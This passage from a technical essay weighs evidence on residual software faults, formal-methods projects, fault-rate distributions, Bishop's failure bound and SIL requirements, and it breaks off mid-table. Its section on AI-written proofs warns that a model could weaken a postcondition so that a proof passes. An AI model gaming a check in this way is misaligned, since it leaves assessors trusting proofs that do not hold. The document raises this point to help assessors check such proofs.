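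The engineers wrote the specification in Z and carried out about 150 proofs on it and on part of the design. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 conditions to prove. About 5,900 concerned run-time errors, which the team checked throughout the program. The other 3,100 concerned function and safety, which the team proved only for the parts at SIL 4, the highest level in the British defence standard. The tools proved about three quarters of the conditions automatically.

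The team recorded 330 faults, counting only mistakes that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. *Fault Breakdown*, a summary of the project's data, gives each phase's share of the faults and of the effort. The last column divides one by the other for the phases meant mainly to find faults.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults relative to effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
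| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | – |
| Z proof | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | – |
| Detailed design, code and informal test | 26.25 | 17 | – |
| Unit test | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | – |

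Z proof and unit testing found almost the same number of faults, a little over 50 each. The proofs took about half a person-year, and the unit tests took nearly five person-years.

The order of the verification phases favours Z proof, which came first and so had the most faults left to find. But two teams had already formally reviewed the specification. The provers found 50 faults in it, while the people deriving test cases from it found four with similar effort. King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the specification more deeply.

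Code proof was at a disadvantage because much of the testing came before it. It mostly found subtle run-time errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. It also revealed one significant bug, which a developer then reproduced by pressing a few buttons. King and colleagues sampled some of the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught those too.

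The authors had not analysed how severe the faults were, and three of the four worked for Praxis. Still, developers who had already used careful reviews found many additional faults with a small amount of proof.

Their paper has no count of defects after delivery. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) has a chart of Praxis projects that gives 0.22 defects per KLOC for a 1997 project, probably SHOLIS, judging by the date. That would be about six defects in 27,000 lines of Ada, or 29 if Praxis counted all 133,000 lines.

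### The air-traffic system CDIS

CDIS displays flight and weather information to air traffic controllers in London. Praxis delivered the system, which has nearly 200,000 lines of C, in 1992. The developers specified most of it formally but attempted few proofs. They designed some modules with formal notations and others, including the user interface, informally.

Praxis gave its fault records to outside researchers, and Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) published the analysis in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*. Finney (1998) reports the figures in a thesis. Before delivery, code reviews found 340 faults, unit tests 725, and system and acceptance tests 2,200. The developers made almost as many fault-related changes per thousand lines of code in the formally designed modules (19.6) as in the informally designed ones (21.0). Unit tests, however, found fewer faults in the formally designed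 modules, 0.46 per module compared with 0.70.

The difference was larger after delivery. By June 1994, about two years later, the formal modules had needed 59 changes in 103,000 lines, or 0.57 per KLOC. The informal ones had needed 126 in 78,000 lines, or 1.61 per KLOC, which is 2.8 times the formal modules' rate.

The defect density for the whole system depends on what one counts. Hall (2019), the chief designer, reports about 0.75 defects of all kinds per KLOC in the first 16 months. The 185 changes in Finney's table come to 1.0 per KLOC, and the 273 problems that users and developers recorded by June 1994 come to about 1.4. CDIS went into operation only in autumn 1993, so it was in live use for less than half of the two years.

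### Later projects with even lower counts

Praxis's best-known defect figure comes from MULTOS CA, a certification authority for smart cards. Hall and Chapman's account of the project, *Correctness by Construction* (2002), gives the system's size as about 100,000 lines of code. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) mentions a one-year warranty and gives a rate of 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code, which would be about four defects.

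A chart in Hall's 2007 paper shows when mistakes made in the specification were found. The developers found 57 while working on the architecture, 14 in design, 38 while coding and 23 in their own tests. The customer's tests found four more, and one survived into operation. About a fifth of these mistakes lasted until someone ran the program, despite the formal notation.

Tokeneer is much smaller, with about 10,000 lines of SPARK. Praxis built it for the US National Security Agency to demonstrate how to develop a highly secure system. It controls entry to a protected room using smart cards and fingerprints. Hall's chart shows a defect density of zero for a 2003 project that is apparently Tokeneer.

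Engineers used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro. They started from an abstract model and added detail in steps, proving that each new version was faithful to the previous one. A tool then translated the last version into Ada. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, report more than 110,000 lines of B models and 86,000 lines of Ada. After the proofs, nobody found a bug in testing or in nearly nine years of operation. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre worked for ClearSy, which develops tools for the B method.

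| System | Code | Use of formal methods | Known defects per KLOC after delivery | What counts, and for how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDIS | About 200 KLOC of C | Specification and part of the design, few proofs | 0.75 | Defects of all kinds, first 16 months |
| CDIS, formal modules | 103 KLOC | As above | 0.57 | Changes to delivered code, about two years |
| CDIS, informal modules | 78 KLOC | Informal design within the same system | 1.61 | Changes to delivered code, about two years |
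| SHOLIS | 27 KLOC of Ada | Z proofs, run-time proofs, functional proofs at SIL 4 | 0.22 (probably) | Neither rule nor period stated |
| Line 14 | 86 KLOC of Ada | Proof at each step from model to code | 0 | Any bug found, 1998 to 2007 |
| MULTOS CA | About 100 KLOC | Formal specification, SPARK for part of the code | 0.04 | Defects, apparently in the one-year warranty |
| Tokeneer | About 10 KLOC of SPARK | Z specification and proofs about the code | 0 (apparently) | Neither rule nor period stated |

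### How much credit the methods deserve

Hall compares the defect density of 0.04 for MULTOS CA with 1.05 for organisations at CMM level 5. Hall takes the CMM figures from a book by the consultant Capers Jones, and they are almost identical to those in SEI's chart. The factor of 26 between the two densities reflects differences in staff, product, counting rule and period as well as the effect of the method.

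CDIS is a fairer comparison because Praxis wrote all the modules for one customer. But Praxis used formal design mainly in the critical modules and gave those to its best developers. Users also notice a fault on a screen sooner than one in a network protocol, which makes the informally designed user interface look worse. Finney concludes that there was no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. Pfleeger and Hatton warn more generally that careful analysis is difficult when people don't think about evaluating a method until they have used it.

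CDIS also had no control group developed without formal methods, since even the informally designed modules belonged to a formally specified system. The researchers found unusually simple, loosely connected code throughout, whatever the design method, and thought the formal specification was probably the reason. If so, comparing the modules understates the benefit of formal methods. Simple code is also easier to test, and Praxis tested CDIS thoroughly, under a contract that required the unit tests to execute every statement.

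IBM made a similar comparison for CICS, its transaction processing system. In the eight months after a 1990 release, code specified in Z had about 2.5 times fewer problems than the other code. Finney points out that only 37,000 of the 768,000 lines came from full Z specifications and that IBM had not chosen those parts at random. It is unclear from the published papers whether the comparison included old code, whose problem reports went back many years.

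British Aerospace came closer to an experiment by having two separate teams develop the same small device, which stops classified messages from reaching the wrong network. The engineer using formal specification asked about 60 questions about the requirements, compared with about 40 from the engineer using conventional methods. About 19 of the 60 concerned data, compared with four of the 40. The extra questions uncovered an exceptional case that the customer's requirements had left out, and the conventional design missed it. Each team had only one engineer at this stage, so the difference could come from the engineers rather than the methods, but it fits what happened on SHOLIS.

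Garbett, Parkes and colleagues observe in *Secure Synthesis of Code* that such comparisons are rare. The strongest causal evidence therefore concerns finding mistakes in specifications, while the evidence on delivered defect density comes from expert teams that did many other things well.

The lowest densities also rest on very small counts. If defect discoveries follow a Poisson process, finding none in 10 KLOC is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to 0.3 per KLOC, and finding four in 100 KLOC is compatible with up to 0.09. These figures therefore don't show whether Tokeneer or MULTOS CA has the lower defect density.

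A period without reported failures can also mean that few of the conditions that trigger the faults have occurred. A fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 hours has only about an 8% chance of appearing in a single installation's first year. Line 14's record is stronger evidence because trains ran on it every day for years, although normal passenger service would not have exercised every rare combination of inputs.

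### Faults that survive a proof

Hall, an enthusiast for formal methods, calls the idea that they lead to zero-defect software "nonsense". He adds that proof is no more a guarantee of correctness than testing. A proof that covers one step between the requirements and the processor can't detect faults introduced at another. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin proposes that developers show separately that the design fulfils the requirements, the source code fulfils the design, and the compiled code fulfils the source code. They would also have to show that run-time errors can't contribute to a dangerous failure.

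On SHOLIS, the first gap was between the specification and what the users needed. System validation tests found 71 faults, more than Z proof and code proof combined. Many came from the requirements or from mistakes in expressing them in Z. Code proof cannot catch these faults because it checks the code only against the specification.

SPARK's proof model couldn't handle rounding precisely, and unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations that used fractions. Device drivers had no formal specification, so the provers had to assume how they behaved. The compiler's optimiser had a bug, so the team switched the optimiser off.

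Spinellis (2008) read the source code of what appears to be Tokeneer and found problems in less than an hour, in the second file he opened. In one logical expression, a failed check would leave the system-fault flag unchanged, and a successful check would clear it. He doubted that this was right and objected that the code did not explain the apparent departure from the specification. An hour's reading is not enough to estimate a defect density, and the expression may be harmless. But a careful reader could evidently still find code to question despite the reported count of zero defects.

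Compilers provide a harder test because researchers can generate millions of programs and compare the results. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because the formal model of the processor omitted that limit.

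In the verified stages, however, the testers spent about six years of processor time and found none of the wrong translations that they had found in every other compiler. This is better evidence for proof than any of the densities in the table, because the testers searched for faults and applied the same method to unverified products.

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs in three research systems that coordinate several computers, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven of the 16 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. A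 testing toolkit aimed at the boundaries of the verified code could detect 13 of the bugs.

So proof and testing complement each other better than a walkthrough and unit tests often do. In *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Mentre (2016) uses the SHOLIS figures to argue for combining proof and testing. The controller's testers should concentrate on the sensors, drivers, timing and compiler, and on whether the written rule for starting the press is the one the factory needs.

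### When AI writes the proofs

Proof has been rare in industry partly because few engineers can do it. Language models may change that, and proofs suit them unusually well because a small checking program can reject a wrong one. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code that met each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automated proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On the simpler task of proving existing Dafny code, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so the 2025 results probably understate what current models can do.

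These rates measure how often a model satisfied a specification it was given, not defect density. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a machine controller.

Z proof and code proof together took 7% of the effort on SHOLIS, which also suggests that making proofs easier would not by itself greatly reduce the total effort on such a project. Developers would save more if they could safely reduce unit testing, which took 25%.

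Automation could lose part of the benefit. King and colleagues classified 32 faults found through one kind of Z proof. In ten of them, the specification described the wrong behaviour or left a value undefined, and the engineers noticed only because they had to think hard about what it meant. A model might complete the same proofs in minutes and leave all ten faults in place. At least one of the engineers said that people learnt most from the conditions that the tools could not prove automatically.

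An assessor who receives AI-written proofs should check what the model was allowed to assume. A model that can edit the postcondition can weaken it to make the proof easier, for instance by requiring only that the press stops eventually. On SHOLIS, an independent team reviewed the extra rules that the engineers had added to complete their proofs. This review would be more useful when a model has written thousands of lines of such rules.

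### What density to expect

The cases suggest that a team as experienced as Praxis's can expect between 0.04 and 0.75 known defects per KLOC in the first year or so, or about 1 to 15 defects in the manufacturer's 20 KLOC. The upper end is little better than good practice in general, which Ladkin and his colleagues put at fewer than one defect per KLOC, or fewer than 20 in the same code. A firm using formal methods for the first time has no good reason to plan on 0.04 per KLOC.

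An assessor can have much stricter expectations for particular kinds of fault. If the manufacturer proves the whole controller free of overflow and division by zero, the assessor can reasonably expect no such faults in the source code, provided that the tools are sound and the proof's assumptions hold. Under the same conditions, the assessor can expect modules with a complete functional proof to match their specification. CompCert's verified stages are the best evidence that these expectations are realistic.

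A proof about the code gives no reason to expect fewer missing requirements, wrong assumptions about sensors or mistakes in unverified drivers. Formal specification helps to find some of these faults early, but none of the projects measured how many remained. If the manufacturer lists the properties it has proved, as Ladkin recommends, it should therefore also state which modules the proofs cover and what they assume.

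## From faults left in software to failures in service

Even if the manufacturer knew exactly how many faults remained in its controller, it could not calculate a failure rate from that number alone. The second link in its argument, that fewer faults mean fewer dangerous failures, depends on how often each remaining fault causes a dangerous failure.

### How rarely most faults cause failures

The classic data come from IBM. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Edward Adams (1984) asked whether customers should install corrections for faults that had not yet caused them problems. He modelled each fault as causing failures at random at its own rate, and estimated how these rates were distributed across faults. The distribution was similar in all nine products. The first two columns below give rounded averages. Dividing each share of faults by its mean time to failure (MTTF)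 gives the share of failures in the last column.

| MTTF of a fault, in years of use | Share of faults (%) | Share of failures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 1,600 | 28 | 2 |
| 500 | 19 | 4 |
| 160 | 11 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 12 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 30 |

The two most troublesome groups contain 1.4% of the faults and cause more than half of the failures. Removing the 60% of faults that cause failures least often would prevent only about 3% of the failures.

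If 5,000 customers run a program, a fault with an MTTF of 5,000 years will cause a failure for one of them each year on average. To estimate such rates, Adams had to know how much customers used their machines. Most fault data come without any measure of usage, as Derek Jones points out in the 2020 mailing-list thread to which Ladkin also contributed, but IBM had one because it charged customers by machine usage. Adams could include only faults that somebody had found, so those still hidden probably caused failures even less often.

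He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive corrections comes from fixing a small number of faults with high failure rates, which customers find early in a product's life. For most faults found after some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer should install the correction only once the fault had caused trouble, partly because corrections can introduce new mistakes. Waiting for a failure is not acceptable with a guard interlock, but correcting its software can also introduce new mistakes.

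### Measuring individual faults

NASA sponsored experiments at Boeing that measured the failure rates of individual faults under controlled conditions. *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) reported the first six programs, and *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) added more. For each program, a programmer wrote code to a set specification. The researchers ran it on random inputs and compared its output with that of an older program that people had used for some time. When the outputs differed, the researchers corrected the fault and continued. They then restored all the original faults and repeated the process with new inputs, 50 times for each program in the second study.

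One program had 15 known faults. The most common made it fail on 47% of inputs and the rarest on about one input in 250,000, a difference of more than 100,000-fold. Correcting the first five faults cut the program's overall failure probability from 0.70 to about 0.002 per run. Those five had therefore caused more than 99% of the failures, and the other ten were still in the program.

Comparing different programs by their fault counts works no better. When two programmers solved the same problem, one program had four known faults and initially failed on 0.13% of inputs, while the other had seven and initially failed on 77%. A program for a different problem had only one known fault but failed on 17.5% of inputs, over 100 times as often as the program with four. After the researchers corrected that fault, they saw no failures in 22,000 further runs.

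Nagel and Skrivan found that each correction tended to divide a program's failure rate by a roughly constant factor, so the logarithm of the rate fell almost in a straight line. In the second study, the slope of this line varied surprisingly little with the programmer's experience or the programming language. But the starting point varied enormously, so estimating the failure rate from the number of faults left would still require test data for the same program.

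These were small programs, each written by one person for the experiment, but the main findings have held up unusually well. The Shape of Code blog post *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) lists two later replications by other researchers, in a field where replication is very rare. *An experiment in software reliability*, which reports NASA work on radar-tracking software, also found widely different fault rates and an approximately log-linear pattern.

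### A hundred rare faults or one common fault

Suppose two manufacturers each deliver a controller with 20,000 lines of code. The first program contains 100 faults, all from the group that Adams found caused failures least often, and each has a mean time to failure of 5,000 years. The second contains a single fault from the group that caused failures most often, with a mean time to failure of 1.6 years.

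first program: 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures per year, or one in 50 years

second program: 1 × 1/1.6 = 0.625 failures per year, or one in 1.6 years

The second program fails about 31 times as often as the first, even though it has only 0.05 faults per KLOC, close to the best figure that Praxis reported for a large system. The first program has 5 per KLOC, which is worse than good commercial practice. A buyer who chose the controller with the lower fault density would see about 625 failures a year in a fleet of 1,000, instead of about 20.

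If one program contained all 101 faults, removing the 100 rare ones would leave only one fault but cut the failure rate by just 3%, because the remaining common fault would cause the other 97% of failures.

Rare faults still matter at the higher SILs. An MTTF of 5,000 years is a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If all 100 faults in the first program were dangerous, their combined rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ would be within the SIL 1 band but far above the SIL 3 band. Assuming no hardware failures, a SIL 3 controller could contain at most four dangerous faults, even from Adams's rarest group.

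### Faults found before and after release

The faults that testers find might at least show which parts of a program customers will find more faults in. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) tested this idea in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, using samples of 140 and 246 modules from two releases of a telephone switching system.

Faults found after release were concentrated in a few modules, with 10% of modules containing all of them in one release and 80% of them in the other. But most of the faults that testers had found earlier were in modules that had none after release, 93% in one release and 77% in the other.

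*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), a summary of this work from Fenton's group, suggests that finding many faults before release is more likely to indicate thorough testing than poor quality. For an individual module, pre-release fault density "tells us worse than nothing" about quality. The summary also links this result to Adams, since testers can remove many faults that would almost never have caused a failure in service.

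Later studies contradict the strongest part of this result. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects, where modules with no later faults contained only 13% to 36% of the pre-release faults. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) used five releases of a mobile switching product from Ericsson, where the share was 2% to 26%. In those releases, modules with more faults before release also tended to have more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88.

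The studies counted later faults differently. Fenton and Ohlsson included site tests and the first year of operation, Andersson and Runeson included the first months of operation, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only site tests. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Adding faults that customers found could only reduce the share of pre-release faults in modules with no later faults, which would move the second replication further from the original result.

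A more plausible explanation is that testing effort varied. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe another study in which 94% of the faults found in the field were in modules where testing had found few faults. The same developers' next project used the same languages and tools but did not show this pattern. That study's researchers attributed the difference to how much effort the teams had put into reviews and tests.

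The manufacturer therefore can't interpret its test records without knowing how hard the team looked for faults. Even where the fault counts before and after release agree, they don't show how often the software will fail, because some faults may cause failures 100,000 times as often as others.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The oldest Anthropic describes was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, an attacker could use the fault to crash a machine remotely. The model found it in a search of about 1,000 runs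 that cost less than $20,000 in total.

Most of these claims come from Anthropic, which sells such models, but others can check a corrected fault in public source code. The OpenBSD fault is a good example of how long a fault can go unnoticed, because ordinary use had not led anyone to identify it in 27 years. It may have been extremely rare by the standards of Adams's table, although nobody knows whether it had occasionally caused crashes that went unexplained.

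An attacker who knows which input triggers such a fault in effect chooses the operational profile. Even if normal traffic would supply that input only once in a hypothetical ten million machine-years, the attacker can send it immediately and repeatedly.

This reverses the comparison between the two controllers. In normal use, the program with 100 rare faults is much safer than the program with one common fault. But if attackers can reach both over a network, the first program gives them 100 possible ways in, and a tool that searches the code may find a rare fault as easily as a common one. So the total number of faults can matter more for security than for accidental failures. The manufacturer can use the same kind of tool to find rare faults before attackers do, but it can't use failure-free hours under normal conditions to predict how an attacker's inputs would affect the controller.

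### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

If software faces no attackers and has run for a long time, a count of its faults can still put an upper bound on its failure rate. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows how to calculate that bound.

They assume that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that engineers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that a correction leaves the rates of the other faults unchanged. Take a fault with a rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it causes no failure in T hours, and therefore stays in the program, is e^(−rT). If it is still there, it contributes r to the program's failure rate, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution after T hours is therefore

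r × e^(−rT)

A fault with a high rate has almost certainly shown itself and gone. A fault with a very low rate is probably still there but hardly matters. The worst fault lies between these extremes. To find it, differentiate the contribution with respect to r and set the result to zero:

e^(−rT) × (1 − rT) = 0

r = 1/T

At this rate, the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The values below are for 10,000 hours of operation.

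| Failure rate of the fault, per hour | Probability that it is still there | Expected contribution, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

However often a fault causes failures, its expected contribution after 10,000 hours can't exceed 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the program started with N faults, their contributions add up to at most

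λ ≤ N / (eT)

The bound can be calculated without knowing each fault's failure rate. This is useful because Adams found that those rates vary greatly, as did Nagel and Skrivan. However, the bound applies to the expected failure rate, so a particular program may fail more often than the bound.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is at most about four times too high. The Boeing program with 15 known faults can be used to check this, because its fault rates cover about that range. After 10,000 runs, the bound on its failure probability is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per run. The expected contributions of the 15 measured faults add up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the bound.

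Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the bound with real failure records. In an experiment on three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The one time that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced. In two older industrial data sets, the mean time to failure (MTTF) sometimes dropped below the predicted minimum, apparently when people started to use the software differently. A telephone switch sometimes had an MTTF more than ten times the predicted minimum.

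For the experiment, N was the number of faults found by the end, and for the industrial systems it was assumed to be 1.5 times the number of known faults. The comparisons therefore support the formula when N is reasonably accurate, but they don't show that anyone can estimate N before the failures occur.

### How many dangerous faults each SIL permits

Bishop turned the bound around to find out what it would require of software at each SIL. If N counts only dangerous faults and λ is the highest rate that the SIL allows, then

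N ≤ e × λ × T

He set T at 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, because developers can rarely test the final system for longer. The SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour then gives 2.718 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁴, or about 0.27 dangerous faults.

| SIL | Limit, per hour | Permitted dangerous faults | Probability of having none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
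| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

The figure of 0.27 is an average number of dangerous faults per program, so 100 programs from the same process could contain 27 between them. If no program has more than one, 73 have none. If some have several, more than 73 have none, so a program has at least a 73% chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop calls this chance the probability of "perfection", although such a program may still have harmless faults.

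At SIL 3, at most about one program in 370 may leave the process with a dangerous fault. The bound replaces tens of millions of hours of testing with 10,000 hours and a very strong belief that the program has no dangerous faults. Reviews and proofs could support that belief, but nobody knows how strongly.

The failure-rate limit is ten times stricter at each successive SIL, so the permitted number of dangerous faults also falls tenfold. Bishop thinks this partly justifies the stricter techniques at higher levels. But moving up one CMM level seems at best to halve the number of defects, and nobody has shown that the techniques added at each SIL reduce it tenfold.

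A developer can also reach the limit by increasing T. After a million hours of operation with corrections, a program with 0.27 dangerous faults would meet SIL 3. The developer can also make faults less dangerous. If a watchdog circuit stops the press whenever the program crashes, a fault that causes a crash no longer counts towards N, even if nobody has found it. Bishop recommends paying more attention to such design measures. He would also apply the limit only to the dangerous faults that diverse subsystems share, so each subsystem could have more dangerous faults than the limit allows.

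### A SIL 1 project

Bishop tested the idea on an anonymous safety-related system built with a SIL 1-compliant process. The application had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, or four per thousand lines, and 25 of them (3%) were dangerous. He describes the data as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

From the rate at which discoveries were slowing down, he and his colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 faults remained when operational testing began. Applying the share of dangerous faults found earlier gave one or two dangerous ones. The final test lasted 1,060 hours, so for two dangerous faults the bound predicts an MTTF of at least

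2.718 × 1,060 / 2 = 1,440 hours

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours.

| | All failures | Dangerous failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated faults left | 20 to 40 | 1 to 2 |
| Predicted minimum MTTF | 72 to 144 hours | 1,440 to 2,880 hours |
| Faults found in 3,000 hours | 7 | 0 |
| Observed MTTF | about 430 hours | no failure in 3,000 hours |

Bishop concludes that the bound appears to be conservative if the estimates of remaining faults are right. The figures for all failures support this conclusion, since the equipment did three to six times better than the predicted minimum. The figures for dangerous failures are much weaker evidence, because even if the true MTTF had been 1,440 hours, the equipment would have had a 12% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. With a true MTTF of 2,880 hours, the chance would have been 35%.

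SIL 1 requires an MTTF of at least 100,000 hours for dangerous failures, which is 35 to 70 times the predicted minimum. The prediction is a worst case, so the system might have met the limit, but 3,000 hours are far too few to show it. Bishop also made a more generous estimate by assuming, "quite unjustifiably" in his words, that 3% of failures are dangerous, the same share as for faults. That gave 14,000 hours, a seventh of what SIL 1 requires. The system met its actual safety requirements only because measures outside the software made most dangerous failures harmless.

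So a team could follow the SIL 1 process and still have no evidence that its software met the SIL 1 failure rate. This is one project, but one of very few with published fault counts, test hours and operating records.

### Why program size matters

Bishop estimates that the same process would do much better on a smaller program. With 10,000 lines of code instead of 200,000, developers might start with about 40 faults, one of them dangerous, and release the program with about 0.05 dangerous faults, which is less than the 0.27 that SIL 1 permits.

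The smaller program accounts for only part of this improvement. The figure of 0.27 assumes 10,000 hours of testing, but the real project had 1,060. With 1,060 hours, SIL 1 would permit only 0.029 dangerous faults, and the small program would also exceed that limit.

Bishop's estimate also scales faults in proportion to code. By Agrawal and Chari's equation, a program with a twentieth of the code has about 40% as many defects, rather than 5%. One or two dangerous faults would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.8, and the small program would not reach SIL 1 even after 10,000 hours. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.06 to 0.37, between a module's size and its total number of faults. Neither result comes from safety software or concerns dangerous faults specifically, but they make it risky to scale down a fault count by size alone.

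Program size still very likely has some effect. A developer who keeps the safety function in a small separate program has less code in which to make dangerous mistakes, and can realistically review all of it or prove it correct.

### Where the assumptions fail

The bound is proportional to the estimate of N, so an assessor who thinks there are two dangerous faults when there are really 20 will accept a limit that is ten times too low. Bishop's estimate for the SIL 1 project assumed that the faults still hidden were as likely to be dangerous as those already found. They may be less likely to be dangerous if testers looked hardest for dangerous faults, or more likely if dangerous faults tend to remain in emergency code, which seldom runs.

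Underestimating the number of faults does the least harm when the missed faults are very rare. A fault with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour adds at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to the total failure rate, whether or not anyone counted it. It does the most harm when the missed faults have rates near 1/T, because such faults can remain undetected and still cause failures often enough to matter.

Estimates of less than one fault per program are especially hard to support. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that its process leaves a dangerous fault in fewer than one program in 370, a company would need about 1,100 comparable programs with no dangerous faults. The same test for SIL 1 would need only 11. Few companies have written 1,100 comparable programs, and none could be sure it had found all the faults.

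The failure rate can jump when the operational profile changes. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software with several modes of use, each with its own faults. When users switch to a new mode, the relevant T goes back to zero. Once people have used all the modes for long enough, the original bound applies again to the total time. This is reassuring for a fleet already used in every kind of factory, but not for the first customer to use the controller in a new way.

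Nagel and colleagues measured what such a change can do to individual faults by rerunning two of the programs with a very different distribution of inputs. A fault that had caused a failure in about one run in 100 never appeared in the new experiment, while another became more than five times as frequent. The overall failure rate at the start hardly changed in either program, because the increases and decreases averaged out. A controller with one or two dangerous faults has too few for this averaging to help.

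The bound also assumes that engineers correct each fault after its first failure. If they need d failures to identify it, the limit becomes

λ ≤ Nd / (eT)

Bishop says d is normally 1 during development but much larger in operation. If customers report only one failure in ten, or if engineers can't reproduce what customers describe, the permitted number of dangerous faults falls to about a tenth.

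Corrections can also introduce faults. A fault introduced after 9,000 hours of operation has had only 1,000 hours to cause a failure by the time the total reaches 10,000. It can contribute up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the maximum for an original fault. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this difference shrinks as operation continues, but if a manufacturer releases new features every few months, some of its code will always have been in use for only a short time.

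The zero-failure formula, 3/T, requires the opposite policy, because it applies only to software that nobody changes. An assessor therefore has to decide which policy the product's history matches. N/(eT) is lower than 3/T when there are fewer than about eight faults, but it is a limit on an average and depends on someone's estimate of N. The 3/T figure comes from the record alone and has a stated confidence.

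In a mailing-list post, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Bishop (2016) suggests an argument that doesn't use the failure rate. It applies when a system has few dangerous faults, operators are likely to get each one fixed after it causes a failure, and a fallback usually prevents an accident. If every fault is fixed after its first failure, two dangerous faults can cause only two dangerous failures, even if thousands of controllers run for decades. Bishop adds that the software's initial failure rate then has little effect on long-term safety, and that the argument still holds if the operational profile changes, because the change affects when the failures happen but not how many there can be.

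This would suit a press with an independent mechanical brake. If the interlock is the only thing that stops the press, someone may be injured before the manufacturer knows there is a fault to fix.

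## What service records show about certified systems

The equipment in Bishop's SIL 1 project ran for only 3,000 hours. Railways and process plants have used thousands of SIL 3 and SIL 4 products for decades, and the published totals run to hundreds of millions of operating hours. These records are the best place to check whether developers who follow the stricter techniques achieve the stated failure rates.

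### Accident-free hours in railway signalling

In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), the retired signalling engineer Roger Short set out to check the SIL 4 figure against experience. He writes that the figure began as "a matter of opinion". The experts who wrote the railway standards believed SIL 4 methods would keep systematic failures between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, but they had far too little evidence to confirm it. By 2019, railways had tens of thousands of items of equipment claimed to meet SIL 4.

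His formula divides the number of unsafe failures, F, by the number of installations, N, and their time in service, T:

λ = F / (N × T)

Short found usable figures for five fleets. Four are types of interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from sending two trains onto the same piece of track. The fifth consists of on-board units for ERTMS, the European train control system.

| Fleet | Basis for the estimate | Equipment-hours |
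| --- | --- | --- |
| ERTMS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018, with the hours cut to a third | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007, the first in 1985 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014, over an assumed 20 years | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
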